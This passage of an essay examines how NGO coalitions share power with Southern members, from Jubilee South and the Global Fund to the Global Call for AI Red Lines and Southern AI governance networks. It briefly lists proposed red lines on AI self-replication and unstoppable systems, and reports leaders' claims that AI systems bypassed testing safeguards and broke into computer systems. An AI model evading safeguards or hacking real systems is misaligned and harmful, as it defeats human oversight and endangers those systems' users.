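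Most of the public evidence comes from ActionAid and people who worked for it, and nobody can know how ActionAid would have developed if it had stayed in London. The reform also needed the consent of the British organisation that stood to lose power. Joanna Maycock, who headed ActionAid's European office, said in Devex's *Power sharing deters large NGOs from moving to Global South* that the change meant giving up power, which was why some large NGOs were unwilling to follow. A coalition of separate NGOs has no single owner who can hand over control, so its members would have to agree on new rules among themselves.

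### Leaving: Jubilee South

Southern debt campaigners formed their own group rather than wait to be given control. Jubilee 2000 brought together activists from North and South who wanted creditors to cancel poor countries' debts by the end of 2000. Many Southern members considered the debts illegitimate and wanted more than relief. In January 1999, its Latin American and Caribbean branches issued their own declaration in Honduras, the Tegucigalpa Declaration, which Third World Network published in part. That November, activists from several continents met in South Africa and founded Jubilee South. They wanted to work "with, not for" Northern campaigns, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Jubilee South summit* (1999).

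According to Kasama (2001), the newsletter of a Philippine-Australian solidarity network, Southern activists objected that the campaign's international spokespersons came from the North and that its ideas did not fully reflect Southern positions. They rejected the creditors' Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) scheme because governments had to accept economic conditions in return for debt relief. They also offered these points as self-criticism, which suggests they thought they should have pressed their views earlier.

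By leaving, the Southern groups gained control over their own text, strategy and spokespeople. At a meeting in Dakar in 2000, they demanded total debt cancellation without conditions and rejected the economic programmes of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank (Bretton Woods Project, *Dakar 2000*, 2001). They also planned to build movements at home to pressure their own governments. Northern campaigners attended the meeting, so leaving the joint campaign did not end cooperation.

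There is little sign that their departure changed what creditors did. Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000 Will Disband as Planned* (2000) reported that twenty countries had received some relief by the end of the campaign. Tanzania was still spending $168 million a year on debt, almost twice its health budget of $87 million. According to *Well-Adjusted Debt*, the international movement failed to separate debt relief from the economic reforms that creditors demanded.

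Northern control of the text does not by itself explain that failure. The same study reports that Jubilee 2000 had also called for cancellation without such conditions. The creditors refused, and they might have refused a Southern-led campaign too. Control of the text would have mattered more for the question of whether the debts were legitimate at all, and for what the campaign counted as a victory. A campaigner in London could celebrate a country's entry into HIPC while one in Manila saw it as a defeat.

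The Southern members' departure also didn't change the wording of Northern demands for long, if at all. Six years later, Make Poverty History asked for the cancellation of "unpayable" debts, the formula that Jubilee South rejected. One reason may be that the Southern members organised separately too late. Jubilee 2000 was due to close within about a year, so it had little to lose. Leaving gives a member more influence over a coalition that expects to need it at the next summit.

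Researchers have mostly studied Jubilee 2000's Northern activists, and much of what we know about the Southern side comes from newsletters sympathetic to it. These newsletters show what Jubilee South demanded, but they are poor evidence of how many people in indebted countries agreed with it.

### Who fills the Southern seats?

The same doubt applies to every Southern seat on a board or committee. A sceptic might argue that a typical holder works for an NGO in a capital city, is paid from foreign grants and has never stood for election. If so, the seat gives one educated professional a vote without giving farmers and patients any more say.

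Research on Cambodia gives this objection some support. Suárez and Gugerty (2013), in *Management as Legitimacy*, drew 230 NGOs at random from a government database of 1,240, half of them local and half international. They interviewed the leaders of 135, of which 36 received money directly from a foreign government. NGOs were more likely to have this funding if their staff were better educated and trained, or if they collected more data on their own performance. Locally embedded NGOs were less likely to have it, even after the researchers allowed for size, age and management practices.

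Suárez and Gugerty found that donors tended to fund international NGOs over Cambodian ones, and professional NGOs over less professional ones. They did not measure whether donors avoided NGOs that villagers trusted. They counted an NGO as locally embedded if its director and all its staff were Cambodian and it had no office abroad, so an NGO run by Cambodian graduates in Phnom Penh could get the highest score even if it had no contact with villages. People often summarise the finding as donors preferring managers to organisations with local roots, which goes a little further than the data.

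The researchers spoke to each NGO only once, so the direction of cause is also uncertain. Donors may choose professional organisations, or they may fund ordinary ones and then require them to hire accountants. Either way, the NGOs with foreign money will tend to be the ones with trained staff, so the practical effect for a campaign is much the same.

Those NGOs are also the most likely to take a committee seat. In 2023, Stop Killer Robots expected its committee members to attend monthly meetings, join a subcommittee that also met monthly, go to an annual retreat and contribute to international campaigning. Its 2018 terms had ruled out paying them for this work. The campaign encouraged under-represented organisations to apply even if they did not meet all the criteria. But unpaid seats favour organisations that already have funding, and a village association with one part-time employee could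 hardly do the job.

Dependence on donors may matter more than education. *Whom do international donors support in the name of civil society?* found that all 16 Latin American groups it examined received most of their money from international donors. The study chose groups that already had a grant from an American foundation for democracy, so this result was likely and does not describe Latin American NGOs in general. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Rethinking Development, Aid Dependency and the Future of Cambodia's Civil Society* (2025) describes a persistent expectation that donors will always be there and a habit of repeating their vocabulary. A committee member who uses the funders' language and needs their next grant may vote with them without being asked.

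But the objection is weaker than it seems, because voters do not elect the directors of most Northern NGOs either, and many of those directors work in capital cities and depend on grants. If these facts disqualified Southern organisations, they would also disqualify most of the Northern organisations that hold seats. A Nigerian member can also know things about Nigeria that a Canadian member does not, even if neither was elected. The objection applies most strongly to claims to speak for "the South" or "the poor", and less to a claim to contribute experience that the committee lacks.

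The objection is also a reason to change how seat holders are chosen, and especially who chooses them, rather than to leave the seats empty. Under the 2018 rules of Stop Killer Robots, the steering committee appointed its own members, so a Southern organisation needed the approval of the mainly Northern members already there. At the Global Fund, each constituency decides how to select its own representative. The Disability Rights Fund has taken nominations from outside bodies. It says the World Blind Union nominated Kerryann Ifill, a senator, to the fund's advisory panel. If Southern members choose who fills a seat, the holder has less reason to please the Northern members and more reason to listen to other Southern organisations.

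A constituency needs a reliable list of its members to choose a representative. Of the 230 Cambodian NGOs in the random sample, 16 had closed and another 34 had no current contact details. An election based on such a register would invite fraud by briefcase organisations or produce a tiny turnout. Larger NGOs would also find it easier to campaign for votes, particularly across several languages, and the people the NGOs serve would still have no vote. The Global Fund's Communities seat partly addresses this by requiring personal experience of the diseases or membership of an affected community, though one person with HIV cannot represent all the others.

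Fixed terms give constituents a regular chance to replace a representative who no longer represents their views. Global Fund board members normally serve for two years, but the bylaws do not limit how often a constituency can reappoint the same person. Stop Killer Robots' 2018 rules set no term and provided only for reviewing members who stopped attending or replying. Seven organisations appear on every committee list from 2018 to the latest, and only one of them, SEHLAC, is Southern.

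Term limits would open seats to new organisations, but they would also make things harder for the weaker side. Members need time to learn how treaty negotiations work and which diplomats will respond to them. If the Southern seats rotate every two years while Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch stay for a decade, the Southern members will always be the beginners. Limits should therefore apply to Northern seats too, and terms should overlap so that experienced members can help new ones. Deputies can also provide some continuity. GFAN (2025), a network of campaigners for the Global Fund, listed an alternate member and a focal point for each of the three civil-society delegations.

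Fixed terms work only if the constituency knows what its representative has done. The Developing Country NGO Delegation to the Global Fund's board has a useful practice of reporting back. Twelve days after the board met in Lilongwe in November 2024, the delegation issued *Key Outcomes from the 52nd Global Fund Board Meeting* (2024) for civil-society and community groups that had not attended. The delegation made clear that the document did not represent the views of the Secretariat or the board. An NGO in Zambia could use such a report to object before the next meeting.

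The bylaws do not require these reports, so a less diligent delegation could stop reporting. They do require minutes of the board's decisions, but these go to board members. A reporting duty would be stronger if delegates had to say how they voted and why, because a summary of the board's decisions does not show whether a delegate opposed them. But delegates would then have less room to compromise quietly, and some might take popular positions they knew would lose.

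The law also limits how far a representative can follow instructions. Members of the Global Fund's board represent their constituencies, but they must also act in good faith in the best interests of the Fund. A delegate whose constituency wants a grant that she believes would damage the Fund has conflicting duties. Directors of charities in many countries have a similar duty to the organisation they govern. A campaign that wants its Southern members to act on instructions from their regions would need to give them a separate forum for this, such as a members' assembly that approves the text, and leave the accounts to a board with the usual legal duties.

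## Who decides in AI risk coalitions

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appears to have no members' assembly to approve its text, since its main page describes none. The Call, a public appeal launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning international prohibitions on AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow. Two non-profits manage it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris and The Future Society, which advises governments on AI policy. Nearly all the other organisations on the page are listed as signatories.

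### Signing the Call

The page names three organisers: Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, who lead, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), mentions "20 partner organizations" but doesn't name them or explain what they did. A partner might have commented on drafts or only passed the finished text to its contacts.

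An organisation joins by filling in a form. The Call invites people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and the organisers review each submission before they publish the name. This review is sensible, since one forged signature could discredit the whole list. But the form only lets an organisation endorse the text, and the page mentions no vote, steering committee or procedure for proposing an amendment.

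The Call had more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations at its launch, and more than 300 individuals and over 90 organisations by July 2026. Roughly a fifth of the organisations are Southern if we count four from China. The Southern organisations include the Nigerian digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, Gambia Participates, AI Safety Vietnam and the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication. Former presidents of Colombia and Peru signed as individuals.

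### Who wrote the text

The organisers have published an unusually detailed page of thanks that records how the call was drafted. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines, Segerie looked into possible appeals, wrote the first versions in February 2025 and coordinated the project until The Future Society joined in July. Two other people spent hours discussing the wording. Many more commented on early versions, including AI safety researchers and three Northern advocacy organisations: the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and SaferAI.

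The page names no Southern organisation among those who commented, though some may have, because the organisers give only part of what they describe as a very long list. They also thank people for translating the Call into Swahili, Portuguese and Spanish, among other languages. Jordan and van Tuijl counted translation among the duties campaigners owe their partners. A translation lets a Tanzanian group read the Call and decide whether to sign it, but it doesn't give the group any power to change what the Call demands.

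One change to the Call's text shows the influence of early and prospective signatories. In the discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the organisers explained that the Call does not mention human extinction because the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers tested wordings on early signatories and settled on the loss of "meaningful human control", which seemed more concrete to policymakers.

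So people who had not yet signed could affect the text because the organisers wanted their names. A former president has much more of this leverage than a media research centre in Nepal, since the launch would have gone ahead without the centre. The organiser did not say whose reactions mattered, and some of those people may have been Southern.

The episode also suggests that Northern safety campaigners did not simply impose their own agenda. Some of them wanted the stronger word and did not get it. One reader asked why the examples did not mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and suspected that the organisers had avoided it to win signatures. An organiser replied that they had included a red line on AI systems that improve themselves, which would come before superintelligence.

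### Applying the test of a decision role

The published documents contain no rule or record showing that an objection from a Southern signatory could have changed or blocked the Call's text, budget, strategy or choice of spokesperson.

The text came from Segerie and those around him. The organisers thank a UN specialist and advisers from the Safe AI Forum, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI for help with strategy. The organisers decide whose signature to publish. The main page describes no role for signatories in deciding the budget.

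Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call at the UN, so someone from the global South had the most visible role. According to the acknowledgements page, a member of the organisers' team had proposed the idea to her. Ressa could presumably have refused to present a text she disliked, and the organisers would have been sorry to lose her. This gave her leverage that Gambia Participates and Paradigm Initiative did not have.

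On this evidence, the Southern organisations participate only by endorsing the Call, and so do most Northern signatories. Effective Altruism Sweden and New Zealand's Peace Movement Aotearoa have no more documented power over the Call than the groups from Bangladesh and Nepal.

The case against ordinary sign-on letters is strongest when a coalition claims to speak for the South, or when its demands fall mainly on Southern countries. Neither is true of the Call, which presents its signatories as supporters and would mostly restrict AI companies in the United States and China. A Southern NGO that reads the text, agrees with it and signs has lost nothing. But the Call's later claims about what the whole world agrees on need more support than a list of names.

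### Choosing the red lines after the launch

The text that organisations signed contains no list of red lines. The organisers say on the website that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. When a critic objected that the central question was what the lines should be, Segerie pointed out that the examples were in the website's FAQ rather than in the core text.

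Leaving the red lines open lets a cautious signatory like Gambia Participates support international limits on AI without committing itself to a definition of mass surveillance that its own government might use against it. But smaller groups then make the campaign's most important choice, where to draw those lines, after the signing.

The website gives ten examples. Six concern uses, meaning what people may do with AI:

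- putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that passes itself off as human
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children
- mass persuasion by AI that is better at it than human experts

The other four concern the behaviour of the systems themselves: uncontrolled cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without permission, and systems that nobody can switch off. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the distinction matters because a ban on a use restricts the user, while a ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not behave that way even when a user asks.

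One person drafted these answers and three others revised them. The version online in July 2026 refers to a March 2026 report on chemical weapons, so the organisers changed the answers after most organisations had signed. A note warns that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views, but readers will still see the examples on the same page as the names.

The organisers also held six workshops within six months, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. Guests included officials from Brazil and India as well as from richer countries. None of the workshops took place in Africa or Latin America. The London meeting brought together 76 experts from 16 countries.

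According to the organisers, the same six risks "surfaced independently" at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive hacking
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They take this as a sign of possible agreement on what the world should consider unacceptable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same campaign convened all six meetings and had already published a list of examples. People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably have similar ideas of what a red line is. A better test would be to ask the same question of a different group with a different host.

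### The same question in Delhi

Something close to that test took place on 18 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network of Southern digital rights groups, held a roundtable called "AI Governance from the South: Redlines to Baselines". The Future Society was one of its partners. The resulting brief, *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), lists 49 participants, none of them from The Future Society. Digital Futures Lab and Paradigm Initiative, which had both signed the Call, took part.

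The participants worked in four groups, on AI markets, labour, ecology and democracy. Each group wrote "baselines", conditions that AI must always meet, and red lines that apply when someone breaks a baseline. For example, one baseline requires companies to disclose the working conditions of everyone who helps make an AI system, and the matching red line bans deploying a system without that disclosure.

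Of the Call's six risks, only autonomous weapons and mass manipulation have clear counterparts among these red lines. The Call's organisers also list a Delhi workshop during the same summit but do not identify it further. If they mean this roundtable, the brief contradicts their statement that the same six risks came up every time. If the workshop was a separate event, two meetings at the same summit produced very different lists. Either way, the list seems to depend a good deal on who hosts the discussion and how they divide it up.

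That applies to the roundtable too. Four people from IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy organisation, designed it, including Shobhit S. and Sanjay, who then wrote the brief. Eight of the 49 participants came from IT for Change. If the host had offered a fifth group on losing control of AI, the brief would probably contain a red line on it.

Reviewers from Edinburgh, Delhi and Research ICT Africa checked the brief, but it records no vote or approval by the participants. Suppose a Brazilian participant disagreed with the red line against any military use of civilian AI. Unlike most signatories of the Call, she had a chance to argue before anyone wrote the text, but nothing in the brief shows that she could have kept the red line out.

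### What each side leaves out

In July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and a second network, the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement that covers many of the same issues. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that they addressed it to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published the full text.

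The table compares the prohibitions and main demands in the three documents.

| Subject | Global Call (examples and six risks) | Delhi roundtable | July 2026 joint statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban without meaningful human control | Ban | Moratorium on sale and use |
| Social scoring | Ban, but not among the six risks | Not named | Moratorium |
| Surveillance | Ban on mass surveillance, but not among the six risks | Ban on mass surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing | Moratorium on remote biometric recognition and spyware |
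| Manipulation | Ban on mass persuasion beyond human expert level | Ban on deepfakes and targeted messages meant to mislead voters | General concern for democratic processes |
| Loss of human control | Bans on self-replication and on systems nobody can stop | None | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Ban on AI that helps to develop them | None | None |
| People who label data and moderate content | None | Full labour rights and joint liability for companies | A worldwide minimum standard for dignified work |
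| Minerals, land and water | None | Ecological limits and consent of affected communities | An end to "AI extractivism" |
| Computing power | None | Fair access, and limits on control by a few firms | A publicly funded global facility |

The three texts agree most clearly on autonomous weapons. They also overlap on surveillance, but the Call's position on it is less certain. Mass surveillance and social scoring are on the Call's list of ten examples but not among the six risks that the organisers say came up at the workshops. Future drafts based on those six would lose one of the main points the Call shares with the Southern networks.

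Even where the texts overlap, their demands differ. The Call would ban AI for mass surveillance, though much would depend on the meaning of "mass". The Delhi participants named facial recognition and predictive policing as examples of what they wanted to stop. A police force that used facial recognition to watch one district might comply with the Call's ban but still be doing what the Delhi participants wanted to stop.

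The Call lists mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but none of the ten examples addresses it. The Delhi participants proposed that nobody be allowed to introduce AI likely to displace many workers without first assessing the effects and preparing to reduce them.

### Why a campaign might leave these subjects out

The organisers have a good reason to keep the list short. They describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which even rival states can agree. China and the United States might both accept a ban on AI that helps terrorists make a virus. They are much less likely to accept a treaty that also breaks up technology monopolies, changes trade rules and gives villages a veto over data centres, so a coalition that demanded all of this might get none of it.

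Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe a case that supports this. During South Africa's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, proposals to cover labour and mining in AI governance came out much weaker after the advanced economies objected. The case shows how rich states keep a subject off the agenda. A campaign that decides such demands are hopeless and leaves out whatever those states dislike helps them do it.

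The Call's case for a treaty also applies to labour. The organisers argue that without common rules, companies will move to countries with weaker ones. According to Shobhit S. and Sanjay, after litigation and publicity about harm to content moderators in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana and kept similar practices. Kenyan law alone could not solve that problem, just as French law alone could not stop a company from training a dangerous system elsewhere.

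The Call does not necessarily have to add labour standards to its text, because a treaty on dangerous AI could leave workers' rights to the other campaigns and institutions that deal with them. But the omission is easier to defend if Southern signatories had a chance to argue against it, and no published document shows that they had one.

The Southern texts also have a large gap, since neither mentions that people could lose control of AI systems. Shobhit S. and Sanjay object that the focus on "AI safety" limits governance to technical and "often speculative" risks and distracts from present inequality. That was already debatable when they published it in April 2026. In September, a group of political leaders said that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*,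 2026). Such an attack could harm a hospital in Accra as easily as one in Oslo, and the Accra hospital might have fewer staff to repair the damage.

The gap does not show that Southern organisations reject the issue. Both networks were addressing meetings about development and fairness, and they may have left loss of control to others to stay focused, as the Call's organisers did with labour. Digital Futures Lab and Paradigm Initiative joined both efforts, so they at least saw no contradiction between them. At a Geneva meeting described in Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants asked for agreed red lines, duties on developers to keep AI controllable, and safety work that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West.

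Southern coalitions also need to be careful about whom they claim to represent. The joint statement ends by appealing to justice for "the people of the South". Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) reports that, in a nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans, about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. These people can still suffer from a data centre that uses up their water, and an NGO may be right to speak up for them. But they have not chosen the NGO's position on computing power or the Call's position on self-replication.

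### A Southern network with its own safety agenda

Some of the organisations and people who endorsed the Call have since started a body whose agenda they set themselves. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began on 20 February 2026, at the same summit as the roundtable and two days after it. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Futures Lab had signed the Call as an organisation, and Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center, had signed as an individual.

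At the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network, Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that many Southern countries are unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon, so their concerns could be missing when others write the standards (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). Civil society groups work closer to the places where people use AI and can notice harms that laboratory tests would miss. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the launch that Kenya was the only Southern member of the international group of safety institutes.

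Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation points out that in some languages, the phrase a pregnant woman uses when her waters have broken translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that passed its tests in English could miss the emergency. This could kill someone even if nobody intended harm or lost control of the system, and an expert who speaks only English would probably never think to test for it.

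The Network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how well AI works in many languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women and others because of their gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including of effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers

None of them is mainly about losing control of AI. Government purchasing is a practical choice of subject because, even without a treaty, a health ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails a test. The Network therefore depends less than the Call on agreement among the great powers. But its tests would have no effect on a dangerous system that a California company never offers to a Southern government.

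In May the Network announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate will co-chair. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), the report will describe how people in the South build and use AI, identify harms specific to those settings, and show where existing safety frameworks fall short. The Network wants to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. It has also asked the UN Global Dialogue for independent testing capacity and more attention to concentrated power and environmental costs, which are close to the concerns of the two Southern coalitions.

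A Southern agenda can still have several sponsors. At the launch, Abhishek Singh, who leads the Indian government's AI programme, recalled that his team had discussed the idea with Aneja a few months before. He also presented the Network as a step towards carrying out promises AI companies had made at the summit. One was to measure how well their models work in different languages, which is also the subject of the Network's first project. The Indian government and the Network may just share a reasonable priority, but publishing a study that embarrassed an Indian ministry would be a harder test of the Network's independence.

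Companies were also involved. According to Digital Watch's summary, Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and shared data. Evaluators need companies' data, and a company that provides it gains some influence over what evaluators can find out.

In her launch speech, Aneja named the founders and the projects but no funder. At least one founder, the Global Center, relies heavily on Northern public money for its other work. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund both of its flagship projects and support an African hub on AI safety that it is setting up with the University of Cape Town. The Global Center has also worked with Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation.

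These grants do not show that Northern funders chose the Network's agenda. The Treatment Action Campaign took foreign grants and kept its own demands, but it had thousands of members to answer to. The Network consists of research organisations, which have no comparable membership and whose staff need the next grant. Its founders chose the projects, so they have a decision role in the ordinary sense, but it may take a dispute with a major funder to show whether they would keep that power.

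### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Call's signatories asked for an international agreement that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. On the same website, the organisers suggest a slower route. States would endorse some first red lines at the Delhi summit in February and discuss them in Geneva in July. By December, they would start work on a UN General Assembly resolution, or willing states would issue a joint statement to launch treaty negotiations. Under this plan, negotiations would only begin at the end of 2026. The organisers may have thought that a bold demand in the Call and a more modest plan on the website would work best together, but an organisation that read only the Call would have expected faster progress.

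Governments have not met either version in full. The closest they have come to the proposed joint statement is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of South Africa and Kenya but not those of the United States or China. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, and for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and bring governments together when AI crosses certain thresholds. The statement is not binding, does not define the thresholds and does not open treaty negotiations.

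Two Northern leaders launched this appeal and it remains open for others to endorse, which is another similarity to the Global Call. Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa was in a stronger position than an NGO filling in a form, because a president has officials who can negotiate the wording before he signs. News reports do not show whether his officials did so.

The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. That timetable runs until November 2027, so the Call's deadline will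 almost certainly pass without the agreement it demanded.

It would be wrong to blame this on how the organisers wrote their text. The United States would also have refused a Call that Southern organisations had drafted from the start, and if that Call had included labour and computing power, it might have met more opposition.

Guterres was speaking in Barbados, at the end of a summit on AI safety. The summit brought together subjects that the Call and the Southern networks had mostly kept apart. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Neither proposal binds any government, but the meeting suggests that a coalition could ask for both.

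If the Call's organisers now pursue a General Assembly resolution, they will need different supporters than they did at the launch. Each state has one vote there, and most states are Southern. Nobel laureates helped get the Call into the news, but a Nigerian or Nepali organisation that knows its foreign ministry may be more useful in winning a vote. Such organisations therefore have more to bargain with than they did when they filled in the form.

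## How an AI risk coalition could share decisions, and the objections

An organisation that can help win its foreign ministry's vote has something to bargain with, but it still needs a place to bargain over the text. In 2026, two efforts brought Southern groups closer to discussions of rules for AI. Both concerned meetings run by governments and the UN, so they offer little evidence about a campaign's own demands, but they are good evidence of how much access achieves by itself.

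### Access in Delhi and Geneva

MAP-AI, short for Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance, is a project of the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, academics, and human rights and press freedom groups. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* (2026), the project supported 52 civil society leaders, most of them from the Global Majority, to attend the Delhi summit in February 2026. It also held two events that week. The larger one had over 400 participants, about 35 per cent of them from North America and Europe, 18 per cent from Africa and 7 per cent from Latin America.

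The 52 leaders gained contacts, a platform and some standing, because the Indian government recognised the larger event as an official part of the summit. MAP-AI's organisers also joined two of the summit's expert groups, and say they helped shape companies' voluntary promises on multilingual AI. But they list the ability to "shape agendas and influence outcomes" as a critical gap.

Four senior staff of the two organisations were blunter a month later. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) wrote that the terms of inclusion in Delhi "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Civil society could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. The four staff concluded that meaningful participation takes more than paying for travel and organising events. Their criticism is more believable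 because they had done both, and so had every reason to call the project a success.

The other effort followed the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Five civil society coalitions wrote a joint account of the meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions were MAP-AI, the Global Digital Rights Coalition, the civil society members of the Gender in Digital Coalition, and the two Southern networks that had issued their own statement that month, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. All five said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments.

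The read-out gave the coalitions a shared record to cite at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It also combined demands that usually appear in separate documents. The two Southern networks' statement had not mentioned weapons of mass destruction, but in the read-out the coalitions ask for a prohibition or moratorium on AI that meaningfully adds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They ask for the same on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that enables lethal force. Elsewhere they ask for minimum standards on labour and ecology. Their list of red lines does not include AI that copies itself or that nobody can switch off, though they warn that human oversight becomes more urgent as AI systems act more independently.

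Participants' main complaint was that they saw no evidence anyone had used their contributions. The complaint comes from a separate meeting of 180 people in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its discussion groups concluded that international AI governance had not kept its promise to be open about how participants' input affects outcomes, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). In one group, several organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue" (Global Network Initiative, 2026).

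The Dialogue's co-chairs have since published their own summary, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists its recurring themes, including human rights, the protection of children and more computing power for developing countries. The five coalitions had asked for similar things, but many governments had too, so the overlap doesn't show that the coalitions changed anything. To show that, the co-chairs would have to publish each group's proposals and explain what was done with them.

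### Six measures a coalition could adopt

The Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner have asked the hosts of future AI meetings for steering committees, travel and visa support, and summaries of how input informed the final decisions (Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*). Governments may take years to agree, but a campaign coalition writes its own rules and could do all of this within months.

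| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main cost | How it could become token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint drafting, with published reservations | Southern partners first see a finished text | More weeks of work, and disagreements that opponents can quote | The secretariat settles the subjects before the co-drafters start |
| Steering seats with a blocking rule | The Northern majority can outvote Southern members every time | Deadlock | Northern members choose who fills the seats |
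| A fund that Southern members allocate | The secretariat decides which Southern work happens | Administration, and members with an interest in the grants | Staff reject applications before the members see them |
| Pay for partners' time | Only organisations with other funding can take part | Salaries | The pay covers meetings but not the reading beforehand |
| Shared spokespeople | Ministers and journalists hear mainly from the North | Training, and a less uniform message | Spokespeople read out statements they cannot change |
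| A published log of proposals accepted and refused | Nobody can tell whether a suggestion had any effect | Staff time, and less candour | Every entry says that the secretariat "noted" the proposal |

Joint drafting has to begin with the first draft. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries should help to originate agreements instead of signing them "after they have been drafted". They write about governments, but an NGO that receives a finished appeal is in much the same position. Even so, people who help to write a text may not support it. The chapter notes that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but none had signed it by July 2025.

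That is one reason to publish reservations. A member that accepts five of six red lines could sign and add two sentences about the sixth, printed on the same page as its name. Opponents would certainly quote those sentences, but a minister who discovers a hidden disagreement can damage a campaign more than one who knew about it from the start.

Committee seats should carry real powers. Hickok and colleagues report that the 2025 AI summit in Paris had a steering committee with members from civil society, and that its impact varied. A blocking rule, such as requiring a majority in both the Northern and the Southern group, should therefore cover the most important decisions: the red lines, the budget and the choice of spokespeople. It need not cover press releases. To limit deadlock, the coalition could agree beforehand that if one red line is voted down twice, the others go ahead without it.

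The fund and the pay are cheaper than they may sound. In a coalition with $1.5 million a year, a committee seat that takes one day a week, or 48 days a year, would cost $12,000 at $250 a day. Four Southern seats would cost $48,000, about 3 per cent of the budget. A fund of $300,000 would take another 20 per cent. The Southern members could elect five people to divide it, and each would leave the room when their own organisation applied. The secretariat would keep a veto over illegal spending because it is legally liable.

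Paying a partner can also make it more cautious, because it could lose the money by objecting. The coalition could reduce this risk by fixing payments for a member's whole term, so that nobody can stop them after an awkward vote. Southern members should also have a say over where the coalition's money comes from. MAP-AI thanked Google and Amazon among the sponsors of its larger Delhi event. Such sponsorship is defensible for a forum that includes companies, but it would be hard to explain for a coalition that wants governments to restrict those companies' systems.

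For spokespeople, language matters as much as nationality. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, said that language barriers were partly why Indigenous, environmental and women's groups were missing, and that regional meetings had worked especially well. A coalition could let its members in each region choose who meets their governments, in the language those officials use. These spokespeople would also need authority to negotiate, so that a Senegalese spokesperson could answer a minister's question in Dakar without first telephoning Paris.

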